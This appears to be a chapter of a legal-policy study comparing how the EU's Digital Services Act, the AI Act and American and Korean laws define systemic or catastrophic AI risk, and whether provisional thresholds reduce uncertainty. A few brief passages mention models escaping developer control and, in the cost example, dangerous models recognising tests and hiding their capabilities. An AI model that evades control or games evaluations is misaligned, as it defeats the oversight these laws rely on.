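Two years before the AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 (DSA) applied the term "systemic risk" to very large online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and to very large search engines. The DSA lists four kinds of systemic risk but doesn't define the term, and its extra duties depend on the number of users. American state legislators later described the harm as a number of deaths or a dollar amount instead.

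### Four categories and 45 million users

Under Article 34 of the DSA, a very large platform must assess the systemic risks that come from the design or working of its service. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025), in a case that Amazon brought, goes through the four categories:

- the spread of illegal content, including offers of illegal goods
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and consumer protection
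- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

These rules apply to a platform once it averages 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the Commission has designated it. The company may then have to change its service to reduce the risks it finds. It must also pay for an independent audit, offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, publish an archive of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data.

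The number of users doesn't depend on how advanced a platform's technology is, so an old platform stays covered for as long as people keep using it. A company can dispute the count, but if the count is right, it can't escape designation by showing that its platform is harmless. In the AI Act, by contrast, 10^25 operations only creates a presumption.

Lawyers disagree about whether the list is exhaustive. Hacker and colleagues say it is not, while the DSA Observatory, a research project on the law, inferred from the Amazon judgment that it is. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, points out that the court never decided this. This matters for harms such as environmental damage, which none of the categories mentions. If the list is exhaustive, a regulator would have to treat pollution from data centres as a threat to public health or to a fundamental right.

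### What the court inferred from size

Amazon accepted that its European store had more than 45 million users, but asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the designation. It argued that the user threshold was unlawful for marketplaces because they don't cause systemic risks. The DSA Observatory's *What makes a risk “systemic”?* explains that Amazon based part of its case on a comparison with finance. Banks are interconnected and can bring each other down. Amazon argued that marketplaces don't form a system in this way, because trouble at one online shop doesn't spread to the next.

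The court rejected this in November 2025. It held that the DSA is about risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, so it doesn't matter whether marketplaces depend on one another. This differs clearly from the meaning of systemic risk in finance. Under the DSA, a single platform can pose a systemic risk because of how many people it reaches.

Amazon also argued that counterfeit and dangerous goods are more common on small marketplaces, since large ones have a reputation to protect. The judges considered this irrelevant even if true. As an invented example, suppose that 5 per cent of a small site's 200,000 users see a dangerous product, compared with 0.1 per cent of a large site's 45 million. The large site is fifty times safer for each user, but it exposes 45,000 people, while the small one exposes 10,000. The court added that a platform of Amazon's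 size could still expose many people to illegal content in the future, even if its past checks were effective.

Amazon claimed that advertisements and customer comments on its store pose little risk to elections or rights because they mostly concern products. But its own advertising rules weakened this claim. They prohibited political campaigns, religious advocacy and discriminatory content, which suggested that people might otherwise try to publish such material there.

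The court was less convincing about platforms that operate in a single country. A social network used by all of Denmark's six million people would fall far below the threshold of 45 million users, yet it could seriously damage a Danish election. Amazon argued that such democratic risks are national, so exempting national platforms made no sense. The judges replied that the EU has a democratic process too, and that a platform in one country is less likely to create risks at EU level. That justifies an EU threshold, but the threshold can still miss a platform that dominates one country.

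EU legislators have broad discretion over complex political and economic choices, so the court asked only whether theirs was "manifestly inappropriate". The judgment therefore doesn't establish that Amazon's store is dangerous, or that 45 million users is the best threshold. A company that challenged the AI Act's compute threshold would probably face the same lenient test. An argument that AI models don't form a system would probably fail too, although the court didn't interpret the AI Act's own definition of systemic risk.

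The judges also considered why legislators had preferred a number to a fuller assessment. Amazon wanted qualitative criteria, or a presumption that companies could rebut, like the one in the EU's competition rules for large digital firms. When preparing the DSA, the Commission had considered criteria based on a platform's social and economic effect, but concluded that judging each case separately could cause legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. The AI Act accepts these drawbacks, since its rebuttals and designations require case-by-case judgement. This allows the Commission to designate a risky model below the compute threshold, whereas a platform with 44 million users stays outside the DSA's special rules whatever it does.

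### What remains of the comparison with banks

Stanescu, who teaches private law at the University of Southern Denmark, compared the DSA with financial regulation in an earlier paper. The DSA Observatory read the judgment as rejecting that comparison, but he replies that the court rejected only Amazon's version of it. He accepts that risk under the DSA doesn't have to spread from firm to firm, but thinks the two bodies of law still supervise companies in a similar way. Both put heavier duties on the firms that could do the most damage and act before the harm happens. Judges in both fields also give the authorities wide discretion, because the decisions depend on difficult predictions.

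He is right about the resemblance, and the AI Act shares it, but it extends only to how regulators treat firms. Bank supervisors know more about the firms when they act. A supervisor who imposes a capital buffer has accounts and a score to work from, whereas the Commission designates a platform by its number of users, and the platform then has to identify the risks.

### How to count users

Even the number of users can be hard to establish. The online fashion shop Zalando sells its own goods and also lets other companies sell through its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA, so only people who saw information from outside sellers should count as users. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), the Commission counted everyone who used the site, more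 than 83 million people, while Zalando estimated about 30 million from the value of outside sellers' sales. Zalando's figure would have put it below the threshold.

Zalando couldn't separate the people who had seen outside sellers' information from those who hadn't. Some products had a single page with the same pictures and text regardless of the seller, and customers learned the seller's name only after a step such as choosing a size. In September 2025, the General Court held that the Commission could therefore treat all 83 million people as exposed to that information. It also rejected Zalando's argument that the rules violated legal certainty.

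The two counts differ by a factor of almost three, whereas the Commission's guidelines under the AI Act expect a provider to estimate its training compute to within 30 per cent. Compute may be a worse measure of harm than the number of users, but companies can measure it more precisely. Under both laws, a company that lacks good information may bear the consequences. Zalando had to accept the higher count, and a model provider that can't prove its model safe has to accept the extra duties.

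These questions are not settled yet. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) reports that Zalando has raised six grounds of appeal, including that the court reversed the burden of proof and wrongly presumed exposure. *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (Tar, 2026) reports that Amazon has appealed as well. The Commission won the Amazon case but has also appealed, arguing that the judges shouldn't have let Amazon use the case to challenge certain provisions of the DSA, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). The appeals appear to be still pending. They can concern only points of law, so the Court of Justice won't recount Zalando's customers, though it could change the rules for counting them.

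### When sound methods disagree

After designation, a platform has to assess its risks, which raises what Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call the "convergence problem". As Hacker and colleagues summarise it, computer scientists, social scientists, engineers and lawyers can each have legitimate ways of identifying and modelling a systemic risk that produce incompatible results. Neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way of making these results converge.

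Suppose a video platform wants to know whether its recommendations harm teenagers. Its engineers set up 1,000 test accounts posing as 14-year-olds and find that 8 per cent of the recommended videos promote extreme dieting. Psychologists follow 5,000 real teenagers for a year and find no average difference in well-being between heavy and light users. Lawyers look at how the service treats children who already have eating disorders and conclude that it violates this small group's rights. The engineers would call the risk high, the psychologists would call it low, and the lawyers would say that the average doesn't matter.

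Each of them modelled something different (what the service shows, how it affects users on average, or how it affects the most vulnerable), and none made a mistake. Ten times as many test accounts and teenagers would make the first two results more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together. Part of the disagreement is therefore about values, because someone has to decide whether serious harm to a few children matters more than the absence of measurable harm to most.

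An auditor can check whether the platform applied its chosen method correctly, but may have no basis for saying it should have chosen another. Two similar platforms could then report opposite findings and both comply with the law. Measures of systemic risk in finance also give conflicting results, and supervisors mostly deal with this by imposing one official score. The Commission could likewise prescribe a method for platforms or AI models. This would make the reports comparable, but the choice of method would determine which harms receive attention.

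The problem is less serious when different methods lead to the same remedy. If the platform can stop recommending extreme diets to minors at little cost, engineers, psychologists and lawyers may all support the change without agreeing on how large the risk is. They will find it harder to agree on switching off recommendations altogether.

### Why some scholars prefer the DSA's approach

Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the more recent AI Act. One reason is that the DSA isn't limited to the most advanced services, so a harmful platform doesn't lose its status because a competitor has built a better one. Another is that the DSA has no "Union market" condition. Both laws rest on the same treaty article about the single market, which suggests the AI Act's drafters didn't need that condition.

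The DSA mainly covers harm that spreads from one user to many others, while the AI Act covers harm that passes down the value chain. A false story that a chatbot invents can spread in both ways if a social network's software then recommends it to millions of people.

Fake nude images show the difference. Under the AI Act, someone has to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, while under the DSA, a very large platform has to consider the images as illegal content, gender-based violence and a violation of rights, whatever model produced them. The same goes for falsehoods that a chatbot generates about an election or a private person, but only if the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine. The DSA would not cover the earlier hiring case, even though it lists discrimination as a systemic risk, because software that companies use to sort applications isn't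 an online platform.

Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to avoid duplicate work when a company builds a model into a very large platform. It presumes that the company meets its AI Act duties if it follows the DSA's rules on managing risk, unless significant risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the company studies the model and the platform together. Microsoft, for instance, would have to study both how often the model gives false answers and how those answers spread once they appear in Bing's search results.

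Hacker and colleagues also report several criticisms of the DSA from other scholars. The DSA has no core definition of systemic risk, so political pressure and bargaining with the platforms could shape what the term means. It can be unclear whether an assessment should cover a recommendation algorithm, the advertising software, the whole platform or something wider. Assessments under the DSA may duplicate or contradict those under other laws. The article on elections and public debate comes with little guidance, which Hacker and colleagues attribute to disagreement among member states about what platforms should do about political speech.

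These serious weaknesses somewhat undermine the case for the DSA as a model. Its list makes it easier for a harm to count as systemic, but leaves companies with little idea of how much harm is too much. The AI Act has the same problem, so on balance Hacker and colleagues' preference seems justified, at least on the definition. But a count of users may not work as well for AI models, given the difficulties with open and unreleased models described earlier.

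### Laws that state the harm in numbers

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, avoids the term "systemic risk". It requires the largest developers to assess "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than one billion dollars in damage to property or loss of property

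The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are above the EU's threshold but below California's. The main duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The definition of harm sets out what those companies should look for, but plays no part in deciding which companies the law covers. Hacker and colleagues recommend the same separation for the AI Act, although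 California's idea of the risk is much narrower than theirs.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought the act largely into line with California's. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had referred to "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage. Nothing in the technology explains why the threshold should be 50 deaths or serious injuries rather than 100, or why the dollar figure doubled. The figures look like the outcome of political bargaining. How much harm counts as catastrophic is a question of values, and elected legislators are the right people to answer it, which they did openly.

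South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European approach. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system if its training compute passes a threshold, which the government has set by decree at 10^26 operations. The act sets no threshold of deaths or monetary damage for these duties.

| Law | What triggers the duties | How the law describes the harm | Who assesses the risk first | Who can change the trigger |
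|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU, then designation | Four categories, no figures | The platform, with an outside audit | The Commission, to keep pace with the EU's population |
| AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations, or designation | A general definition, no figures | The provider | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
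| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The developer | The state legislature |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A compute criterion of 10^26 operations | Risks over the system's life, no figures | The company | The government, by decree |

### Does a number remove the uncertainty?

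California's law sets numerical thresholds for how severe a harm has to be. An engineer and a lawyer assessing the same model at least have to consider the same kind of event, and they can't disagree about whether 60 deaths are enough. This reduces the convergence problem, which is worse when a law uses a phrase such as "negative effects on civic discourse".

The figures don't specify how likely the harm has to be. Suppose a developer's experts think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 5,000 people, and a 1 in 20 chance that it will cause an accident that injures 60. The expected number of victims is 0.5 a year in the first case and 3 in the second. Both events are severe enough, but the law gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so the developer could reasonably count both risks or only the second. The developer also has to estimate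 those probabilities, and the ranges can be very wide, as in the earlier example of a novice with an AI model.

Under SB 53, the developer sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, much as providers define their own tiers under the EU's Code of Practice. The words "materially contribute" also require judgement. If a terrorist gets one useful hint from a model and the other ninety-nine from textbooks, two experts could disagree, even after the attack, about whether the model contributed materially.

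Precise figures also exclude harms that don't come in large single incidents. If criminals use a model to steal $1,000 from each of two million people, the losses total $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these are two million separate incidents. Hiring software that turns away thousands of qualified applicants falls outside the definition because it kills nobody and destroys no property. Fake nude images and election manipulation are also excluded, however many people they affect. These harms may still be illegal under other laws, but a developer doesn't have to look for them as catastrophic risks.

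Even some large, sudden disasters may not qualify. Suppose a gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The death toll is high enough, but the cyberattack part of the definition covers only models acting without meaningful human oversight, and the gang was overseeing this one. The EU's Code of Practice would treat the same danger as cyber offence, without requiring proof of who was in charge or how many people might die.

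## Does writing uncertainty into law reduce it or entrench it?

Carey mainly argues that the AI Act creates more uncertainty than it resolves. He says legislators have made uncertainty a permanent part of the law by basing extra duties on a risk nobody can define well. Other scholars think that authorities sometimes have to act before the evidence is complete, and that rules the authorities expect to revise can help produce the missing evidence. Most of these scholars wrote about other subjects, such as antibiotics and air pollution, so their arguments apply to AI only where conditions are similar.

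### An unknown risk in a legal category

The argument has five steps:

1. Scientists can't yet establish how likely or how severe the harms from general-purpose models are.
2. Legislators need a category anyway, because the extra duties have to apply to some models and not to others.
3. They built the category from models that already existed and from provisional figures such as 10^25 operations.
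4. They left harder decisions, such as which harms to prevent, for the Commission, the Code of Practice and the companies to make later.
5. Uncertainty about the risk therefore becomes a stable part of the law.

Carey objects to the concept of systemic risk, which he thinks causes both scientific and legal problems, but he does not conclude that the EU should leave these models alone. The category came out of political bargaining, so there was no established field of experts on it. Courts, regulators and companies now have to find such experts, and by choosing whom to believe, they help decide what counts as knowledge about the risk.

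Carey compares this with EU fisheries law, using an example from a book by Michael King and Chris Thornhill. The EU regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists thought this would prevent overfishing. (Carey writes that the law set a maximum mesh size, but only a minimum would let small fish through.) Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch the large fish, since they are the most likely to produce large offspring.

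The example shows that a law can outlast the science behind it. But it involves little legal uncertainty, because a fisherman with a ruler could check whether his net was legal. The compute threshold is also fairly easy to check, but it is only as good as the science behind it. The obvious remedy in both cases is to revise the rule sooner, which requires some of the flexibility that Carey distrusts.

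### What the theory adds

Carey relies heavily on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that the function of law is to keep certain expectations stable. Someone who expects sunshine and gets rain changes her expectation, but someone who pays for a car and doesn't get it still expects the seller to deliver, and the law supports her. A threshold that the Commission has to change along with the technology gives companies less stable expectations, because they can rely on the procedure for changing the figure but not on the figure itself.

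Luhmann also criticised legal formulas that leave every decision open and "merely give the impression that something is happening". Carey applies this criticism to the compute threshold because the number doesn't show which harms the law is meant to prevent. He is right about the number, but the criticism fits the threshold poorly because most companies can easily tell whether they are above it.

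Luhmann, in a passage Carey quotes in a footnote, accepts that if the law has to resort to such formulas, "technically informed arbitrariness" is not the worst solution, though not a specifically legal one. That phrase describes the 10^25 threshold well. His criticism fits phrases such as "significant impact" much better than it fits the threshold, since two careful lawyers could apply them to the same model and disagree.

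Carey takes the idea that risk-based regulation is paradoxical from Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation. Such regulation assumes that officials can order and control complicated social problems. Detailed rules make the law predictable, but leave regulators unable to adapt when something happens that the drafters didn't foresee. Looser rules let regulators adapt, but companies can't tell what to expect. The AI Act has both problems because it combines a rigid threshold with a vague definition.

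Carey sees the legislators' late struggle with ChatGPT as proof of the first problem. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* describes the same months as successful adaptation. Both accounts are plausible. But the negotiators were still changing a draft, and a law is usually harder to change once companies have organised around it.

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, because a decision left for later can still be made. Carey thinks the uncertainty will last because every revision has to rely on past models, so the law will always lag behind the technology. But all evidence is about the past, and doctors still get better at treating new patients by learning from earlier ones. The conclusion follows only if revisions also leave officials knowing no more about the harm than before. That could well happen, for example if the Commission merely raised the threshold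 every two years to keep the number of models manageable, but theory can't settle whether it does.

### Managing a risk without understanding it

*Organized Uncertainty* (2007), by the accounting professor Michael Power, describes a similar process inside organisations. Power argues that an uncertainty becomes a "risk" when an organisation brings it into a management system, with a responsible officer, a register and a paper trail. The organisation can then show an inspector that it handled the matter properly, whether or not anyone understands the danger better.

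The Code of Practice raises this worry because so much of what it requires is documentation. A company could produce a long, orderly report even if no test result would have changed its decision. But documentation can still be useful, as when investigators use an airline's maintenance logs to find out why an aircraft crashed.

Van Asselt and Vos (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Uncertainty Paradox*, identify a contradiction in how authorities use science. They acknowledge that a risk is uncertain, but still expect scientists to provide certainty about it. In a later study of EU rules on genetically modified organisms, *Wrestling with uncertain risks* (2008), they find four mechanisms that sustain this paradox:

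- people find uncertainty hard to tolerate
- officials and scientists argue over where science ends and policy begins
- people treat uncertainty as if it were a calculable risk
- the law hands the question to technical experts

The third mechanism is clear in the AI Act, which defines risk by probability and severity but applies this definition to harms whose probability nobody knows. The rebuttal procedure comes close to the paradox itself. Legislators created the class of systemic-risk models because the risks were uncertain, but a provider can leave it only by showing that its model doesn't present those risks.

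This seems to support Carey, but Van Asselt and Vos propose a different remedy in *The Precautionary Principle in Times of Intermingled Uncertainty and Risk*. They want authorities to build information about uncertainty into their decisions. On this view, legislators would do less harm by stating uncertainty openly than by hiding it behind a confident category.

Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, makes almost the opposite complaint to Carey's. She thinks the Act's categories are too fixed, because it treats terms such as "general-purpose AI" and "systemic risk" as settled while researchers still dispute them. She wants legislators to treat categories as provisional and to have multidisciplinary bodies monitor and revise them.

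Each is right about a different part of the law. The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, but only new legislation can change the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The concept that scholars dispute is therefore harder to change than the figure that companies can measure. The reverse would make more sense, but the EU treaties prevent it by allowing delegated acts to alter only non-essential parts of a law.

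### A ban on incomplete evidence

EU courts have long accepted that authorities can act before the science is settled. The best-known case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Doctors can use related antibiotics to treat people. Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed because bacteria in animals might become resistant and pass this resistance to bacteria in humans. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that even the Danish laboratory behind the ban saw no acute threat, since Danish doctors weren't yet using the related antibiotics.

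The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought that a full risk assessment would need figures on how much antibiotic resistance passes from livestock. In December 1998, the Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in animal feed anyway. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the EU courts to annul the ban.

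The Court of First Instance (2002), now called the General Court, upheld it. According to Segnana, the judges held that authorities can act without conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk. Authorities first need a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow. They may depart from their scientific committee's advice, but must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The judges added that scientific expertise doesn't give anyone the right to exercise public authority, so political institutions must decide how much risk is acceptable.

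Pfizer had also argued that the studies linking virginiamycin to antibiotic resistance in humans weren't definitive. The judges replied that the Council didn't have to wait for more research, because waiting until the harm appeared would defeat the purpose of precaution. They also considered such resistance virtually irreversible.

The ban made clear what farmers could put in their feed, although the biology was still uncertain. It also helped produce evidence about resistance in animals. Danish researchers found that resistance to virginiamycin among bacteria from chickens fell after the national ban, which they couldn't have observed if farmers had gone on using the drug. The finding didn't show how much of that resistance had been reaching people.

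However, the Council had presented the ban as an interim measure, open to reconsideration after further investigations. The EU never lifted it, and extended it to the remaining antibiotic growth promoters in 2006. Someone who agrees with Carey could see this as a temporary answer to uncertainty that became permanent, but the authorities may equally have learned more and found that they had been right.

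The AI Act's extra duties are much less restrictive than a ban. They mostly require a company to investigate and reduce risks, and investigating reduces scientific uncertainty. A court would therefore probably let the Commission designate a model on serious but incomplete evidence. The Commission's position would be weakest for harms closest to purely hypothetical. Loss of control might have been one of these in 2024, but that is harder to argue after the attack on Hugging Face.

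The judgment offers less support for the Code's approach to acceptable risk. The judges assumed that political institutions would set the acceptable level of risk, whereas under the Code each provider first sets it for its own models. The case law may also offer little help to people who think the authorities have done too little. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that when people challenge regulatory acts as insufficiently protective, the EU's Court of Justice follows a "quantitative threshold approach". Anyone trying to force the Commission to designate a model might struggle to meet such a test, because few of the relevant risks have reliable figures.

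### When open wording is cheaper

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, legislators do this in advance. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", drivers have to guess and courts decide afterwards. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work each time someone applies it. Rules therefore suit situations that occur often and in much the same form, while standards suit rare and varied ones.

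To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the research needed for a detailed rule on testing AI models costs 10 million euros. Under an open standard, the provider and the AI Office together spend an extra 200,000 euros per model working out what counts as enough testing. The rule pays for itself once it has been applied to 50 models, and the standard is cheaper if there are fewer. If new training methods make the rule useless after a year, it has to be applied to at least 50 models within that year to pay for itself.

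When the AI Act became law, few models exceeded the compute threshold and the technology was changing fast, so Kaplow's reasoning supported open wording. That argument weakens as the number of models grows, because many of them will raise the same questions.

Open wording can also become more precise over time. If the AI Office decides that a test was inadequate and publishes its reasons, the next company knows more about what the law requires. If it settles each case in private, every company has to work out the meaning for itself. The legal uncertainty caused by a vague phrase can therefore be temporary or permanent, depending on whether the authorities publish their reasoning.

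Kaplow's comparison of total costs leaves out who pays them. Andrej Savin, cited in IFOW's *Inside the Black Box* (2025), argues that European policymakers outsource legal uncertainty to companies, which makes the law strategically ambiguous. *Regulating emerging technologies*, a preprint on the drafting of the Code, found that smaller firms preferred legal certainty, while large and influential AI developers often preferred more uncertainty, perhaps because they can pay lawyers to argue for the most convenient interpretation. If so, legal uncertainty could last even if the science improves, because powerful companies benefit from it.

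### Rules that officials plan to revise

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin gave the most hopeful account of open-ended EU law in *Learning from Difference* (2008). They describe a cycle in which EU institutions and member states agree on broad, provisional goals and let national authorities and other bodies pursue them in their own ways. In return, these bodies report their results and compare them with others', and the participants then revise the goals and methods. To keep everyone cooperating, the authorities may threaten an outcome that all the participants would like even less. The Commission's power under the AI Act to impose common rules if the Code failed was a threat of this sort.

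On this account, a vague goal is a reasonable place to start, provided that people compare what they find. The AI Act imposes broad duties, leaves companies some freedom and provides for regular reports to the AI Office. It is less certain whether the Act ensures comparison, because companies send their full results to the Office and publish only summaries. If one company discovers that a common test misses a dangerous ability, its competitors may keep using the test unless the Office warns them.

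Governments have promised to revise their rules much more often than they have revised them. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined 32 American initiatives and found only five that both committed in advance to re-evaluating a policy and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the re-evaluation.

More than half of the 32 programmes failed an earlier check, because the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had carried them out or because they didn't involve substantive changes to rules. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the other programmes changed rules without gathering new evidence, which McCray and colleagues call "changing without learning". Others were "learning without changing". The highway safety agency, for example, published studies on the effects of its rules, but its staff knew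 of no case where it had used one to adjust a rule.

The five that qualified dealt with air pollution, aviation safety, medicines, and human and animal nutrition. The air pollution programme was the most developed. Since 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency has had to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. Its staff summarise the research on a pollutant and outside scientists check the summary. Other officials consider whether to change the standard only after this check.

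Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on airborne particles, with the planned reviews in mind. The agency had first regulated the total amount of particles, because people worried about visible black smoke. Studies later showed that smaller particles had the strongest links to illness, which meant the agency had been measuring the wrong thing. It changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometres, and later added limits for those under 2.5. The equivalent in AI law would be to replace training compute with a measure more closely related to harm.

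But the agency missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders. In each of the three most prominent programmes, the pressure to adapt came from outside the agency. McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons why agencies are reluctant to adapt. Frequent changes make an agency look weak or inconsistent, and reviewing old rules and writing new ones draw on the same small budget. Regulated companies may also prefer a stable but poor rule to a better one that upsets their plans.

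McCray and colleagues also explain why a planned review can reduce scientific uncertainty. Nobody has much reason to pay for research on whether a decision was right if everyone regards it as final, but if everyone knows that officials will reopen it in three years, agencies, companies and campaigners all have a reason to collect evidence. This is the most direct reply to Carey, who treats a provisional threshold as a postponed decision.

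The survey was exploratory, covered only the United States, and looked for examples of success rather than measuring how well adaptive rules work on average. It shows that planned adaptation is possible in important areas, but rare. The AI Act's compute threshold shares only some features of these programmes. The Commission must change it "when necessary", but Article 51 sets no review date, so a court would find it harder to rule that the Commission is late. Even a five-year review cycle would probably be too slow, because the compute needed for a given capability falls so quickly.

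### Making companies produce the evidence

The research also needs funding, and a company may prefer not to look for dangers in its own product because a bad result could bring new duties, lawsuits or delays. The EU's 2006 chemicals law, REACH, addresses this with the principle "no data, no market". Companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year generally have to register it and supply safety information, or they can't sell it.

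In the same year, the American Institute of Medicine proposed something similar for medicines. Regulators would review everything known about each new drug after five years on the market. A new public-private body would raise money for the necessary studies, partly from manufacturers. McCray and colleagues note that this was the only one of their cases in which the regulated industry would have to share the burden of reducing uncertainty after regulation.

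The AI Act's duty to evaluate models also puts much of this burden on companies. Like the chemicals law, it can reduce scientific uncertainty even if lawyers find parts of it unclear. But the results are useful only if the tests are reliable and people outside the company can learn from them. The company also designs most of the tests, so it may leave out the ones it expects to fail.

No such duty can uncover every harm in advance. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that regulation based on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody can know beforehand, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new AI applications. For these harms, incident reports are more useful than forecasts. They come too late for the first victims, but authorities who act on them quickly may prevent the next case.

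### What a test is worth

An example with invented figures shows when a rule that responds to evidence is worth having. Suppose that 10 per cent of new models are dangerous. Leaving a dangerous model unregulated causes a loss of 100. Strict rules prevent that loss completely, but applying them to any model, dangerous or safe, causes a loss of 15. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models but also flags 10 per cent of the safe ones.

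Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 80 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the safe ones, or 170 in all. It misses 20 dangerous models.

| Policy | Total loss for 1,000 models | Average loss per model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave every model unregulated | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 10 |
| Apply strict rules to every model | 1,000 × 15 = 15,000 | 15 |
| Apply strict rules only to flagged models | 170 × 15 + 20 × 100 = 4,550 | 4.55 |

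Without the test, the best policy is to leave every model unregulated, at an average loss of 10. Acting on the test reduces the loss to about 4.6. Decision theorists call the difference, 5.45 per model, the value of the information. If the law doesn't allow the authorities to respond to the result, the loss stays at 10 and the test is worth nothing, however accurate it is. The highway studies that never changed a rule had the same problem. If the authorities respond so slowly that flagged models go without strict rules for half of their time in use, the average loss is about 7.3, and the test loses half of its value.

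Flexibility means companies don't know in advance which rules will apply to them, so they may pay for more legal advice or delay a product. In this example, the flexible rule is still better than the alternatives as long as this legal uncertainty costs less than 5.45 per model.

If dangerous models can often recognise the test and hide what they can do, the test might catch only 20 per cent of them. It would then flag 20 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, and miss 80 dangerous ones. The average loss would be 9.65, so the test would reduce the loss by only 0.35 per model. Even a small loss from legal uncertainty would then outweigh the benefit of flexibility. Carey and his opponents therefore disagree partly about how good the tests are, although neither side usually puts it that way.

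The share of models that are dangerous also matters. With the original test and costs, acting on the test result helps only if that share is between about 2 and 44 per cent. Below that range, so many flagged models are false alarms that applying strict rules to them costs more than it saves. Above it, even the models that pass are risky enough to justify strict rules. Nobody knows the real percentage, so the example can show only what would have to be true for the AI Act's approach to be worthwhile.

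### What would count as evidence

Carey concludes that the Act's vague definitions add to both legal and scientific uncertainty. His case is much stronger for legal uncertainty. A vague statute doesn't reduce what virologists know about viruses, though it can divert money and attention towards the risks that authorities name. His opponents have the better case on scientific uncertainty, because a duty to investigate can produce knowledge even if companies don't know exactly how much investigation the law requires. A flexible rule can therefore increase legal uncertainty while reducing scientific uncertainty.

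The remaining uncertainty comes from disagreements about values. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical limit for harms such as bias or invasion of privacy, so developers, standard-setters and regulators have to decide how much is acceptable. He regards this as a political and ethical judgement as well as a technical one. The law can at least specify who has to make that judgement and defend it.

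The two sides therefore predict different things:

| Kind of uncertainty | What would support Carey | What would support his opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific uncertainty | Reports accumulate, but estimates of harm stay as vague as before. Officials change the threshold without learning more about the danger. | Estimates get narrower, or officials replace a measure because evidence shows that it tracks harm badly. |
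| Legal uncertainty | Years later, lawyers still can't predict whether a model is covered or how much testing is enough. | Guidance and published decisions make most cases predictable. |
| Value disagreement | Companies go on deciding in private how much risk is acceptable. | Accountable public institutions set a level of acceptable risk and defend it openly. |

One way to judge between the two views is to measure how long the authorities take to act once they have good evidence that a rule is wrong. If they take two years and new training methods make each correction obsolete within one, they would stay behind even if every revision were an improvement, and Carey would be right for a simpler reason than the ones he gives. Their response time is a better measure than a few confusing years at the start, which would fit either view, or the absence of a disaster, which wouldn't prove much because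 the models might have been safe without the law.

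## Have the Act's institutions reduced the uncertainty so far?

By early December 2026, the Commission had been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models for only four months. It had used this power mainly to ask companies questions. The Act gives the Commission several ways to learn about systemic risk, but it is too early to judge some of them, and others are hard to judge from outside.

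| Way of learning | What the public knows, early December 2026 | Can outsiders judge it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the compute threshold | A priority since February, with no reported decision | Yes, it has been slow |
| New benchmarks and criteria | The Commission gave the criteria low priority | Partly |
| Alerts from the scientific panel | The panel is still planning its first work | No, it is too new |
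| Designations and rebuttals | Very little | No, they may be confidential |
| Model Reports | Summaries at most | No, they are mostly confidential |
| Incident reports | OpenAI and Anthropic have sent some | Partly |
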